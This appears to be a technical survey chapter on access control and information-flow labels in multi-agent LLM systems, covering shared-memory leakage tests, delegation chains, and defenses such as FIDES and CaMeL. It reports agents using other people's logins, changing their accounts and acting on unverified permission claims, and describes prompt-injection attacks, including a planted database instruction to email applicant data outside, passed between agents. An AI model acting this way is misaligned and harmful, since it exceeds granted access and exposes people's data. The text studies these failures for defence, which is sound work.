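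Agents that used the wrong account did not always change it. With DeepSeek and the plain record, exposure was certain, 31 of 35 runs used the login, and 10 of those 31 changed the other person's account. The formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29%. This underestimates the harm, because the audit counts only changes, and an agent can read someone's entire mailbox without changing anything. The agents rarely noticed their mistake. In a related set of runs, after logging in as someone else, DeepSeek checked the account's profile in 12 of 98 cases and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

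Naming the owner still doesn't enforce access control. A wrong name brings back much of the misuse, and even the right name may not prevent it. In one test, the notes named the right owner, but the prompt included an unverified claim that the agent had permission to use the account. DeepSeek then used the account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Neither model used it without the claim. An agent in a team could receive the same kind of claim from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that a confused deputy depends on the receiving agent treating a request from upstream as authorized.

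### What a test has to vary

Tests of delegated work have to repeat the same request with different requesters. AppOmni's ticket would have had much less effect if the ordinary user had started the agents, so a tester who used only low-privilege accounts could have missed the problem. A tester who used only an administrator's account would miss the opposite fault, where an agent shows a junior user information that user isn't allowed to see. Testers should also include runs started by a schedule or an incoming email, since no particular person makes those requests.

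The tester also has to vary the chain of delegation, running the first agent alone, then with the second, then with another agent between them. In a team of ten, there are 90 message paths along which one agent could recruit another. A program can manage that many, but testing them by hand would be tedious. Splitting the agents into separate teams would reduce the number of paths.

The tester has to vary whose permissions apply at each link. With three possible rules, there are 3 settings for a chain of one agent, 9 for two agents and 27 for three, or 39 in all. Three kinds of requester bring the total to 117 combinations, and running each with and without a planted instruction makes 234 tests. An organisation that has settled on one configuration needs to test only that one, but it should repeat the test whenever someone adds an agent or changes a role, because Hardy's compiler became unsafe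 without any change to its code.

Testers also have to check the right people's access when they score a test. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led toolkit for testing agent teams, gives the tester a list of the fields that the requester may receive and checks whether the agents disclose any others. This works when a junior user asks for data they aren't allowed to see. In AppOmni's case, the administrator received only data they were allowed to see, so the list would have to cover everyone who can open the ticket where the text ended up. *EAIR* also records separately whether a later step stopped the failure and whether the team finished its task.

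Permissions can also change during a run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that withdrawing a permission in the middle of a long task has to interrupt the agents already at work, and that agents can keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. A tester can check both by removing the administrator's role after the first agent hands over the task and seeing whether the second agent still opens the restricted ticket.

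## MemClaw and access rules on a live shared memory

In the ServiceNow case, the platform's ordinary access rules determined what the administrator's agents could read. A shared memory needs its own rules, because one entry can combine several sources and several people's work. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a separate store. The survey describes access-control lists for memory entries as "a natural but unexplored solution", although researchers at Accenture had proposed something similar a year earlier.

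### Permissions based on an entry's sources

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents access rules as two sets of links. One connects each user to the agents they may call, and the other connects each agent to the resources it may open, such as a database. Both sets can change at any time. Every memory entry has a permanent record of who contributed it and when, which agents worked on it, and which resources they used.

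Let A(m) and R(m) be the agents and resources behind entry m. When user u works through agent a at time t, the system can show the entry only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The user must currently have access to every agent that helped write the entry, and the agent must currently have access to every resource used to write it.

Suppose the clinic's records agent opens a patient's file and stores the note "patient 1041 needs forty minutes". The table shows when the receptionist could see the note.

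| The receptionist asks | May she call the records agent? | May the agent she asks open patient files? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records agent | Yes | Yes | Note shown |
| The scheduling agent | Yes | No | Note hidden |
| The prescriptions agent, after losing access to the records agent | No | Yes | Note hidden |

When the clinic withdraws the receptionist's access, nobody has to find and relabel old notes, because the system checks each note against the current links at every request. The drawback is that the scheduling agent can't see the appointment length, even though it needs that information and sharing it would be harmless.

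R(m) lists the resources that agents accessed while creating an entry. If the records agent later answers from the stored note without reopening the file, and saves its answer, the new entry's list could be empty. An empty list meets the second condition for every agent. To prevent this, a developer has to copy the old note's sources to the new entry.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested this kind of tracking in a simulation without language models. A shared memory that checked only an entry's content leaked restricted information. A memory that checked the entry's sources did not leak with either of the two database designs tested, but agents could reuse less of what it stored.

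### What the Accenture experiments showed

Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments with GPT-4o. In the first, five users asked questions about 609 news articles. Every user could use all six agents, so there were no access restrictions to enforce. When half of the questions were common to all users, sharing memory cut database and tool calls by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90%.

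The second experiment gave four business roles different permissions. Sharing again reduced the number of calls. The questions had no reference answers, so the researchers did not measure accuracy.

The third experiment is the most relevant to access control. Five users repeatedly asked the same 100 science questions while the researchers first granted permissions and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and then fell. When the withdrawals began, the memory held answers from the period of widest access, so accuracy would probably have stayed high if users had still been able to read those answers. The fall is indirect evidence that the rule worked, though a few leaks might barely change the average. The researchers also checked which agents and resources each user reached and found none outside the permissions, but this check did not cover memory entries.

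Software can apply the two conditions exactly, but the system also relies on a language model to prepare entries for the shared store. The model is told to keep generally useful knowledge and remove details about the user. If it leaves a private detail in, the access rule will treat that detail like the rest of the entry. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) notes that sharing is safe only if private content never enters a scope that others can read. Rezazadeh and colleagues call their system's adherence to its policies "provable", but they list occasional policy breaches by the model among the system's limitations.

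They call for better tests with several users. *GateMem* (2026) has since provided 91 long episodes with 2,218 hidden checks. It found a consistent tension among completing legitimate requests, enforcing access rules and honouring deletion requests.

### A live service with nested scopes

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests MemClaw, a memory service already in production. Three of the five researchers work at Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw, and the same group wrote the test program, ArgusFleet. They reported several unflattering results and published the event records behind their figures, which makes their conclusions easier to check.

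MemClaw limits access to memory entries using three nested scopes. An entry with agent scope is available only to the agent that wrote it. Fleet scope covers a group of agents, and tenant scope covers everything that belongs to one customer. The clinic would be a tenant, with its front-desk agents in one fleet and its clinical agents in another.

The access rule is

if agent a receives entry m, then a is authorised for the full scope of m

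The access rule has to hold on every path by which an agent can read. MemClaw has two main reading paths. An agent can search for entries similar in meaning to a question, or fetch one entry by its identifier, a unique reference like a file number. Checking only that the agent and the entry belong to the same tenant would let the front-desk agents read clinical notes.

*MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that when a search uses a similarity score based only on an entry's content, the score can't show who may read the entry, where it came from or whether someone has revoked one of its sources.

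### 192 attempts to read eight secrets

For the leakage test, the researchers set up four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one with fleet scope and one with agent scope. ArgusFleet then tried to read all eight secrets on behalf of each of the 24 agents, for a total of 192 attempts.

| | Fleet-scope secrets | Agent-scope secrets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
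| MemClaw should return the secret | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| MemClaw should refuse | 72 | 92 | 164 |

Fetching by identifier returned the secret in all 164 cases where the scopes called for a refusal. ArgusFleet made these requests with a tenant key, a credential that covers everything the tenant owns. It labelled each attempt with a particular agent, but the key did not identify that agent to MemClaw. MemClaw therefore had no basis for refusing, just as the clinic's computer would have no basis for refusing an administrator who was pretending to be a receptionist. The result shows how much a tenant key exposes, so an organisation should not give one to every agent.

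Search returned forbidden secrets in 72 of the 164 cases and missed 4 of the 28 it should have found. These searches also used the tenant key, but each request named the agent's fleet as a filter. The 72 cases show that the filter failed, but they don't show that MemClaw would ignore the identity of an agent with its own key. An application that relied on this filter to separate its fleets would still leak secrets between them.

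Margalit and colleagues conclude that search applied the filter partially, and attribute the four misses to similarity ranking. The totals also fit a simpler pattern, in which the fleet filter did nothing in this test. If search returned every fleet-scope secret to everyone and no agent-scope secret to anyone, including its author, the result would be exactly 72 leaks and four misses. Other combinations could produce the same totals, and the published event records should show which one occurred.

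### An agent's identity, found and then ignored

The researchers ran a smaller test to find out whether agents could cross fleet boundaries with their own credentials. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level. Level 1 lets an agent write in its own fleet, and level 2 also lets it read from other fleets.

| Credential | Entry requested by identifier | Correct result | Result on 30 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
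| Tenant key | Any fleet | Returned | Returned |
| Agent key, level 1 | Own fleet | Returned | Returned |
| Agent key, level 1 | Another fleet | Refused | Returned |
| Agent key, level 2 | Another fleet | Returned | Returned |

A single wrong result revealed a fault in the code that fetched entries. MemClaw had correctly identified the level 1 agent, but this code compared only the tenant and ignored the agent's identity, fleet and trust level. Anyone who had a valid key for the tenant and knew an entry's identifier could read that entry.

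Identifiers are poor secrets because they can appear in logs, messages and provenance records. In another MemClaw experiment, each entry included its parent's identifier so that a reader could trace its history. An agent that could read a summary could have used the parent's identifier to fetch a restricted original.

The operators fixed the fault the next day by adding the missing scope check. In a larger retest, level 1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read from other fleets, while all 36 permitted reads by level 2 agents succeeded. MemClaw now reports a forbidden entry as not found, so the refusal doesn't confirm that the entry exists. With only 36 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 9.6%. The evidence for the repair doesn't depend on the retest alone, however, because the researchers had also traced the fault to specific logic in the code.

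Other memory software has to guard against the same mistake. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes how a user working for one agent could guess or collect the identifiers of another agent's memories. Its interface now checks both the agent and the identifier before changing a memory, and gives the same refusal whatever the reason. All its users still share one access token, so it can't keep human operators apart.

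Margalit and colleagues did not test the boundary between customers, or tenants. Their abstract says that tenant isolation held, but every experiment used a single tenant, and their limitations section lists cross-tenant tests as future work. For the clinic, a leak to another company would probably be worse than a leak between two of its own fleets.

### No leaks in 80 searches

Another experiment in the same paper found no leaks through search. One agent stored 40 facts with fleet scope. Three agents in its fleet and two outside it then searched for each fact. The agents in the fleet found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and the outside agents found it in none of their 80.

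Chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the leakage test. If each search had an independent 44% chance of leaking (72 of 164), the probability of no leaks in 80 searches would be 0.56⁸⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁹. Margalit and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The outsiders searched only once for each fact, while agents in the fleet could keep trying for 30 seconds. A single search might have missed a few leaks but probably not all of them, because stored facts were normally searchable straight away. The two experiments also used different texts and may have passed the fleet filter to MemClaw differently. Running the leakage test's secrets through the other experiment's search code would help distinguish between these explanations.

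A company that ran only the experiment with 80 searches would have reported a leak rate of 0%, with a 95% confidence interval up to 4.6%. That interval accounts only for chance variation among similar searches, not for a different kind of search that fails nearly half the time. The leakage test alone could overstate the leak rate if its high result came from the tenant key or the way it set the filter. Testers should run both, and repeat them with the keys their agents use.

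### Faults in the tests themselves

The researchers also found mistakes in their own measurements. An early version of the study reported that a new entry took tens of seconds to become visible to other agents. ArgusFleet had written all the facts before queuing the searches, so the measured delay included the time each search spent waiting and grew as the researchers added searches.

A repeat measurement of the delay used eight facts, each searched for as soon as MemClaw had stored it. Each fact appeared in the first search for it, after a median of 0.83 seconds, about as long as any search takes. MemClaw does the slow work before it confirms a write. In the tested setting, writes took a median of 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% took 19 seconds or more when many agents wrote at once.

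A test of contradictions had different flaws. When two entries conflict, MemClaw should mark the older one as outdated. The researchers first found this mark in 0 of 200 cases because they looked for it in MemClaw's reply to the write, but MemClaw checks for contradictions only after replying. They had also chosen a type of fact that MemClaw did not treat as having a single value, so part of the check never ran. After they corrected both mistakes, MemClaw handled the contradiction properly in all 90 cases where it had accepted both entries.

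From the start of the reported run, MemClaw preserved all 50 provenance chains of four entries, with the correct author at every step. ArgusFleet had supplied the links between entries, so this shows that the service keeps the links it receives, but not that a real agent would record them correctly. The researchers had to limit writes to eight per second because MemClaw rejects anything above ten, and earlier runs had lost parts of chains to these rejections.

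### Corrections that look like duplicates

MemClaw runs a duplicate filter before its contradiction check, so the check covers only entries that pass the filter. Suppose the clinic's memory contains "Patient 1041 is insured by Alder Health", and the billing agent learns that the patient has switched insurers and submits "Patient 1041 is insured by Birch Health". The two sentences differ by one word, so the filter may reject the new one as a near copy before the contradiction check can run on it. If the billing agent assumes from the rejection that the memory already has this information, the old insurer stays on file.

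*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes the risk that a search returns an entry that closely matches the question but no longer reflects what the team has agreed. In the clinic, every later search for the patient's insurer would return the wrong company. No access rule would help, because all the agents are allowed to read the entry.

How often this happens is less clear. In the contradiction test, ArgusFleet wrote two pairs of conflicting entries for each of 100 facts, one pair with its entries written one after the other and one with them written simultaneously. MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 entries and detected a contradiction for only 98 of the 200 pairs.

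Most of the rejected entries were exact copies of stored text. A correction can't be an exact copy, because at least the value must differ. If both pairs for a fact used the same two sentences, 200 of the 400 entries would have been copies, leaving only six other rejections. Margalit and colleagues say they could not cleanly separate blocked corrections from repetition in their own test material, so six is a guess. But it suggests that the filter blocked far fewer corrections than the 49% detection rate might imply.

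In the test, search also never returned two active versions of the same fact. This is weak evidence that the memory was up to date, because a blocked correction leaves only the wrong version in memory. A better test would query the current value and compare it with the last value an agent tried to store.

The researchers suggest either checking for contradictions first when an entry states a fact in structured form, such as patient, insurer and company name, or requiring a closer match before the filter rejects such an entry. They did not test either change. Agents that write at the same time would still need an agreed order. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, the documentation for another memory product, warns that removing duplicates does not determine which agent's update to keep.

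### Three ways to check ownership

A service can avoid mixing users' memories by giving each user a separate store, but this takes a lot of resources at a large scale. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes a production service that must manage memories for 400 million users. Each user's separate collection would need its own indexes, write log and settings. A pooled collection shares these across users and relies on a user-ID filter to keep their memories separate.

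*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a pooled search returns another user's entries. Lin and colleagues report that three measures each blocked the resulting leaks in experiments with invented users: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner during the search, and checking each result's owner before passing it to the model.

All three worked, but they have different weaknesses. A divided store makes legitimate sharing harder, and a filter protects only the searches that apply it. Neo4j says one of its message searches accepts a session identifier but does not filter the results by it. A developer who saw the identifier in the request could easily assume it kept conversations apart.

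Checking ownership only after the search can leave a user with too few results. Suppose a search returns the 20 closest entries from a pool in which only 5% belong to the user. On average, one entry is left after the check, even if the user has many other relevant entries further down the list. *AIM* (2026) avoids this by enforcing ownership in the search index, so other users' private entries never take up any of those 20 places. Checking the results as well would still be sensible, because it could catch private entries returned by a search that ran without the ownership filter.

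So and colleagues, whose agents rarely used the other people's logins they retrieved, saw a similar result in a simulated shop. The top five retrieved notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, yet the agent did about as well as without memory and was no more likely to open another customer's data. The records had still reached the model, so a tester who checked only the agent's actions would have missed the exposure.

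Filtering by owner is also too restrictive for entries that a team means to share. The clinic's billing agent may need a note that the scheduling agent wrote, but a filter that returned only the billing agent's own notes would hide it. Shared entries therefore need a scope as well as an owner. Neither the scope nor the owner limits what an agent does with an entry after a permitted read.

### Testing a change of access

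MemClaw's experiments did not include an agent that lost access partway through. Lin and colleagues propose testing this with an assistant that stores restricted project settings and uses them to write handover notes. The tester runs the same history three ways: a collaborator keeps access to the settings, loses it, or loses it and later gets it back.

After the collaborator loses access, the assistant should leave the settings out of the next handover note. Once access returns, it should include them again, even if it still has a record of the earlier refusal. The tester logs separately what the memory returned, what reached the model and what the assistant disclosed, because the note could correctly omit the settings even when the memory wrongly returned them.

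For a service like MemClaw, the tester should also save the entries' identifiers before access ends. After it ends, the tester should try searching for the entries and also use the identifiers to fetch them directly. Restoring an old backup needs its own test, because it may bring back deleted entries and withdrawn permissions.

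## FIDES, CaMeL and labels that travel with data

Access rules like MemClaw's have no effect after a permitted read, but information-flow control still applies because each item's label carries over to whatever an agent makes from it. Ordinary code checks the label before the agent sends anything, so the protection doesn't depend on a language model understanding or following the rule.

A label has two parts. The confidentiality label lists who may learn the item's contents. The integrity label records how much the clinic trusts the item, usually as "trusted" or "untrusted". A doctor's note in the clinic's own records would be trusted, but an email would be untrusted because a stranger could have written it or hidden an instruction in it.

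When an agent combines items, the result takes the strictest combination of their labels. If R₁ and R₂ are the lists of permitted readers, and t₁ and t₂ are the levels of trust, the combined label is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

When an agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either item is untrusted. An agent may send an item only if every recipient is on that item's list of permitted readers. For actions with serious consequences, a policy can also require that the decision be based only on trusted information.

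### A refused message in the clinic

Suppose the records agent, the scheduling agent and the billing agent are arranging a follow-up. The doctor's note is trusted, and only the records agent, the scheduling agent and the patient may read it. There is also an email, apparently from the patient, which is untrusted. Those three may also read it, as may the billing agent.

| Step | Who may learn the result | Trust | Decision |
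|---|---|---|---|
| The records agent reads the doctor's note | Records, scheduling, patient | Trusted | Allowed |
| It tells the scheduling agent "forty-minute epilepsy review" | Records, scheduling, patient | Trusted | Allowed |
| The scheduling agent reads the email, which asks for Thursday and gives a new phone number | Records, scheduling, patient | Untrusted | Allowed |
| It writes "Thursday at 2, forty minutes" to the billing agent | Records, scheduling, patient | Untrusted | Refused, because billing is not on the list |
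| It tries to text a reminder to the new number | Records, scheduling, patient | Untrusted | Refused, because the number came from an untrusted email |

The last refusal could prevent the earlier accident in which a reminder went to the patient's employer. The refusal before it, of the message to billing, is harder to judge. The message doesn't mention epilepsy, and billing needs the date and length for the claim. But the length, forty minutes, came from the doctor's note, and the software can't reliably tell how much a sentence reveals about its sources.

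A message's label depends on what the agent had read, whatever the message's wording, so labels would restrict even the coin-flip message, which revealed nothing by itself. They would also have blocked the copying in the ServiceNow demonstration, provided the restricted ticket's text kept its list of permitted readers, which didn't include the ordinary user.

Labels would not protect John, the customer who bought two heart-monitoring devices, because if Alice is allowed to read each of the three tables, the combination rule lets her read all three together. They also would not stop user B's definition of "last year" from misleading user C if C is allowed to read B's note and the system trusts it.

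### What the planner sees

The simplest design gives the agent one label for everything in its context. After reading a single email, the agent is untrusted and can do little that matters. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this with the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and uses the tools, while a second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

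*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes FIDES. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also ask the quarantined model a question about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable.

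Some tasks require the planner to use an email's content, such as booking a meeting only if the email contains a request for one. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's output to "yes" or "no", and a policy can let the planner act on that one bit, which is too little to carry a hidden instruction. The planner can also open a variable in full, but the planner's context then takes on that variable's label.

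CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is stricter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. A malicious email can change a value, such as an address, but it can't add a step to the program.

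| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner sees | The request, results that fit its current label, and the names of hidden variables | The request and descriptions of the tools, but no results |
| When it plans | One step at a time | Before the program runs |
| Where untrusted text goes | Variables and a quarantined model | Variables and a quarantined model |
| Where the policy applies | Before each tool call | Before each tool call |

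Neither system makes untrusted text harmless. Costa and colleagues point out that instructions in an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

### Security and completed work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace with planted instructions. The table shows results for GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks completed with no attack present. The last column is the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

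| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Plain agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

At most about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against the plain agent, although the researchers say almost all did. There were 152 successes, and AgentDojo pairs its tasks and attacks into at least 629 cases.

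The policy also stopped every attack on the plain agent, so the benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under the same protection. Averaged over the four settings, the plain agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% under the policy, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's completion rate under the policy was 16 percentage points higher than the plain agent's. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3 points, but that is for o1 with the policy switched off.

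The zeros depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but a clinic doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. They also hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so the experiment is better evidence about planted instructions than about private data going to the wrong colleague.

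Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair because a protected agent fails a task if the policy blocks a step, while the unprotected agent may do anything. Real products often ask a person to approve each important action. When this approval was required, a plain agent running on o3-mini completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50.1%, and a successor called Prudentia completed 59.1%.

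Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can look for a permitted way to do the task. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, or mark it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over all completed tasks) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The experiment assumed that people would catch malicious requests. If a receptionist endorsed a long letter without noticing a hidden instruction in it, the clinic's system would treat that instruction as trusted.

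CaMeLoT improves on CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a clinic that requires a doctor's approval before every referral could reject a program that lacks this step at the start, instead of discovering the problem halfway through. The check only approximates what loops do, so it may also reject some safe programs.

### When the message itself becomes the instruction

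FIDES and CaMeL were each designed around a single planning agent. If that agent delegates to another, the second agent normally treats the message as a request from its own user, and therefore as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can defeat the protection.

They ran CaMeL on each of three agents and asked the coordinator to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept this text away from their planners. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, whose planner read the hidden instruction as part of the request. The notification agent messaged Julie and emailed the outside address.

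The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that some request can cause it in any team with an untrusted source, assuming users can ask an agent to pass one result to another tool or agent. As with McCullough's connected machines, the whole system can break a rule that each of its parts meets.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message that the next planner reads and a set of variables that it can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its record of where the data came from and who may read it. The clinic's coordinator could write "Book the appointment described in the attached details" and attach the records agent's reply as a variable.

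On a team version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without any protection, the success rate varied widely between models: 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were cases of boundary laundering.

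These experiments used no policies about who may receive which data. They show that planted text did not change what the agents set out to do, but they do not show that private data reached only the people allowed to see it. With the same settings, the clinic's scheduling agent could still put a diagnosis in a calendar title.

Most of the drop in task completion came from CaMeL itself. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned close matches instead, and the program continued unchanged.

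*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive design, in which the second agent can still call tools after reading untrusted data, but the labels limit which calls it can make.

### Labels in files and shared memory

Multi-CaMeL covers a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and conversations between peer agents for later work. Other 2026 systems address parts of these two problems.

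*SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels through both messages and memory retrievals, and a model's explanation can't remove a label. *Flowsh* (2026), which controls the commands agents run on a computer, stores labels with the files, so the labels remain after a session ends. In *Kairos* (2026), anything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything the agent has already read. Without such a rule, an agent could save a diagnosis in one session and retrieve it in the next with no restriction attached.

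Stored labels need protection too. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that an attacker who can write to the memory could change a label, so it protects labels cryptographically. It can run underneath FIDES, which would then use labels from earlier sessions in its decisions.

### Trusting another organisation's label

If the clinic receives a message labelled "trusted" from an insurer's agent, it first needs to check that nobody changed the label on the way, which it can do with a digital signature. The clinic may also want evidence that the insurer's agent runs the software it claims to run. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Omega that provides this evidence by including a cryptographic record of the sender's full software configuration in messages between agents.

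Neither of these makes the contents safe. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that a message from a verified sender can still contain malicious instructions. It proposes that the receiver keep the verified source attached to the information and check it again before any protected action. The clinic would apply its own rules to the insurer's message, because a correctly signed "trusted" label shows only the insurer's judgment.

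*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) applies a similar approach to outside tools. A signature identifies the exact release of a tool, but a separate program, the broker, controls which items the tool's destination may receive. The broker labels each reply as though it could contain anything the destination is cleared to receive. This caution means that even a harmless reply from a highly cleared service comes back heavily restricted.

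The tracking also needs software that every message passes through. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a label follows an untrusted instruction from one agent to another and blocks the second agent's action, but only if the instruction travels on a channel the system controls. If the first agent can send the same text through another channel, the second receives it without a label. Even on a controlled channel, enforcement ends when the message is delivered, and *Agent libOS* (2026) states that it cannot control what the recipient does afterwards.

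### Labels that only get stricter

A model's answer may depend on anything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a model an open problem and says that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. One experimental method regenerates an answer from only the inputs that seem to have influenced it, so the new answer can carry a less restrictive label. FIDES doesn't use this method.

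The restrictions accumulate quickly. Suppose that for each item an agent reads, there is an 80% chance that a given colleague is allowed to read it, independently of the other items. After the agent has read ten items, the chance that the colleague is still allowed to receive its output is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this effect, known as label creep, without language models. Each agent's task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which introduce a sensitive label. The paper measures the share of calls that introduce this label or run under it, as a rough indicator of how much work a strict policy might block.

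With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. This complicates the earlier argument for a coordinator, which was that it gave the clinic one obvious place for a filter. Every sensitive item that passes through the coordinator tightens the coordinator's label, and then the labels on whatever it forwards.

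Spreading the work over more agents reduced label creep, and so did giving only a few of them the sensitive tools. But if every agent can write to every other, going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Even with ideal connections between agents, much of the work remained under sensitive labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to release information.

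### Deciding what to release

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a label blocks a recipient, reading more data cannot remove the block. Removing a confidentiality restriction is called declassification, and it requires either someone to approve the exception or trusted software to produce a version that is safe to share.

In APPA, an approval covers one exact action and leaves the label unchanged, so the next message needs its own approval. The clinic could also resolve the refused message by registering a program that takes the doctor's note and returns only the appointment length, under a rule that lets billing see that length. A temporary agent can read untrusted material separately and return one of a few fixed answers without changing the main agent's label, although the temporary agent could still choose the wrong answer.

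APPA also checks the label that a tool call would produce before the call runs. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. Checking only the agent's label before the call would allow the email, because that label does not yet reflect anything confidential. APPA includes the ledger's restrictions in its check and blocks the email.

In 1,320 protected test episodes, APPA allowed no attacks and completed between 64.2% and 91% of the work. Those results depend on the policies the researchers wrote. A release program that accidentally leaves the diagnosis in its output would pass every label check, because the policy labels its output as safe.

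Staab and colleagues, who tested agents on sequences of office tasks, argue that no predefined policy for sharing information can cover every situation a personal assistant meets. The lists of permitted recipients in their test resemble FIDES labels, but the agent has to infer them from the social context. Li and colleagues, who proposed adapting an answer to the person asking, similarly object that classical flow control handles implied meaning poorly.

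A clinic could use labels to set firm limits, such as never sending a diagnosis to an employer, and let a model decide what to share within those limits. Someone would still have to supply the labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found labelling designs in eight academic papers but in none of the production systems or plugins it reviewed.

### The case for fixed boundaries

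Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can never guarantee that an agent will ignore planted instructions. Real instructions and outside text reach the model in one stream, and an attacker can imitate any wording that marks the real instructions. They want ordinary software to limit the agent to a fixed set of actions, track labels on memory and outputs, and separate the part that reads untrusted material from the part that acts.

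The argument is convincing about guarantees, though the proof is only a sketch. It doesn't show that a trained model will fail often, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The claim also covers only actions and flows that the policy forbids, so a user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful.

Like GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL let through none of the 949 attacks. For both, attackers' true success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. There is an argument that multi-CaMeL also blocks attacks nobody tried, while a cleverer attacker could change GPT-5.5's result. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale attempts by people who adapt their attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

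### What remains to test

The code that enforces labels is small enough to test thoroughly. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, there are 2⁵ × 2 = 64 labels and 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs to combine. A program can check all of these pairs, and all 64 × 5 = 320 decisions about whether an item with a given label may go to a given reader, without running a language model.

Tracking labels through a program is harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL's interpreter, acknowledge that it misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email asks for a quick appointment. If the email doesn't, the interpreter may still treat "no" as trusted, although the value depended on the email. Multi-CaMeL's argument relies on the interpreter catching such cases, so testers should write programs designed to expose any it misses.

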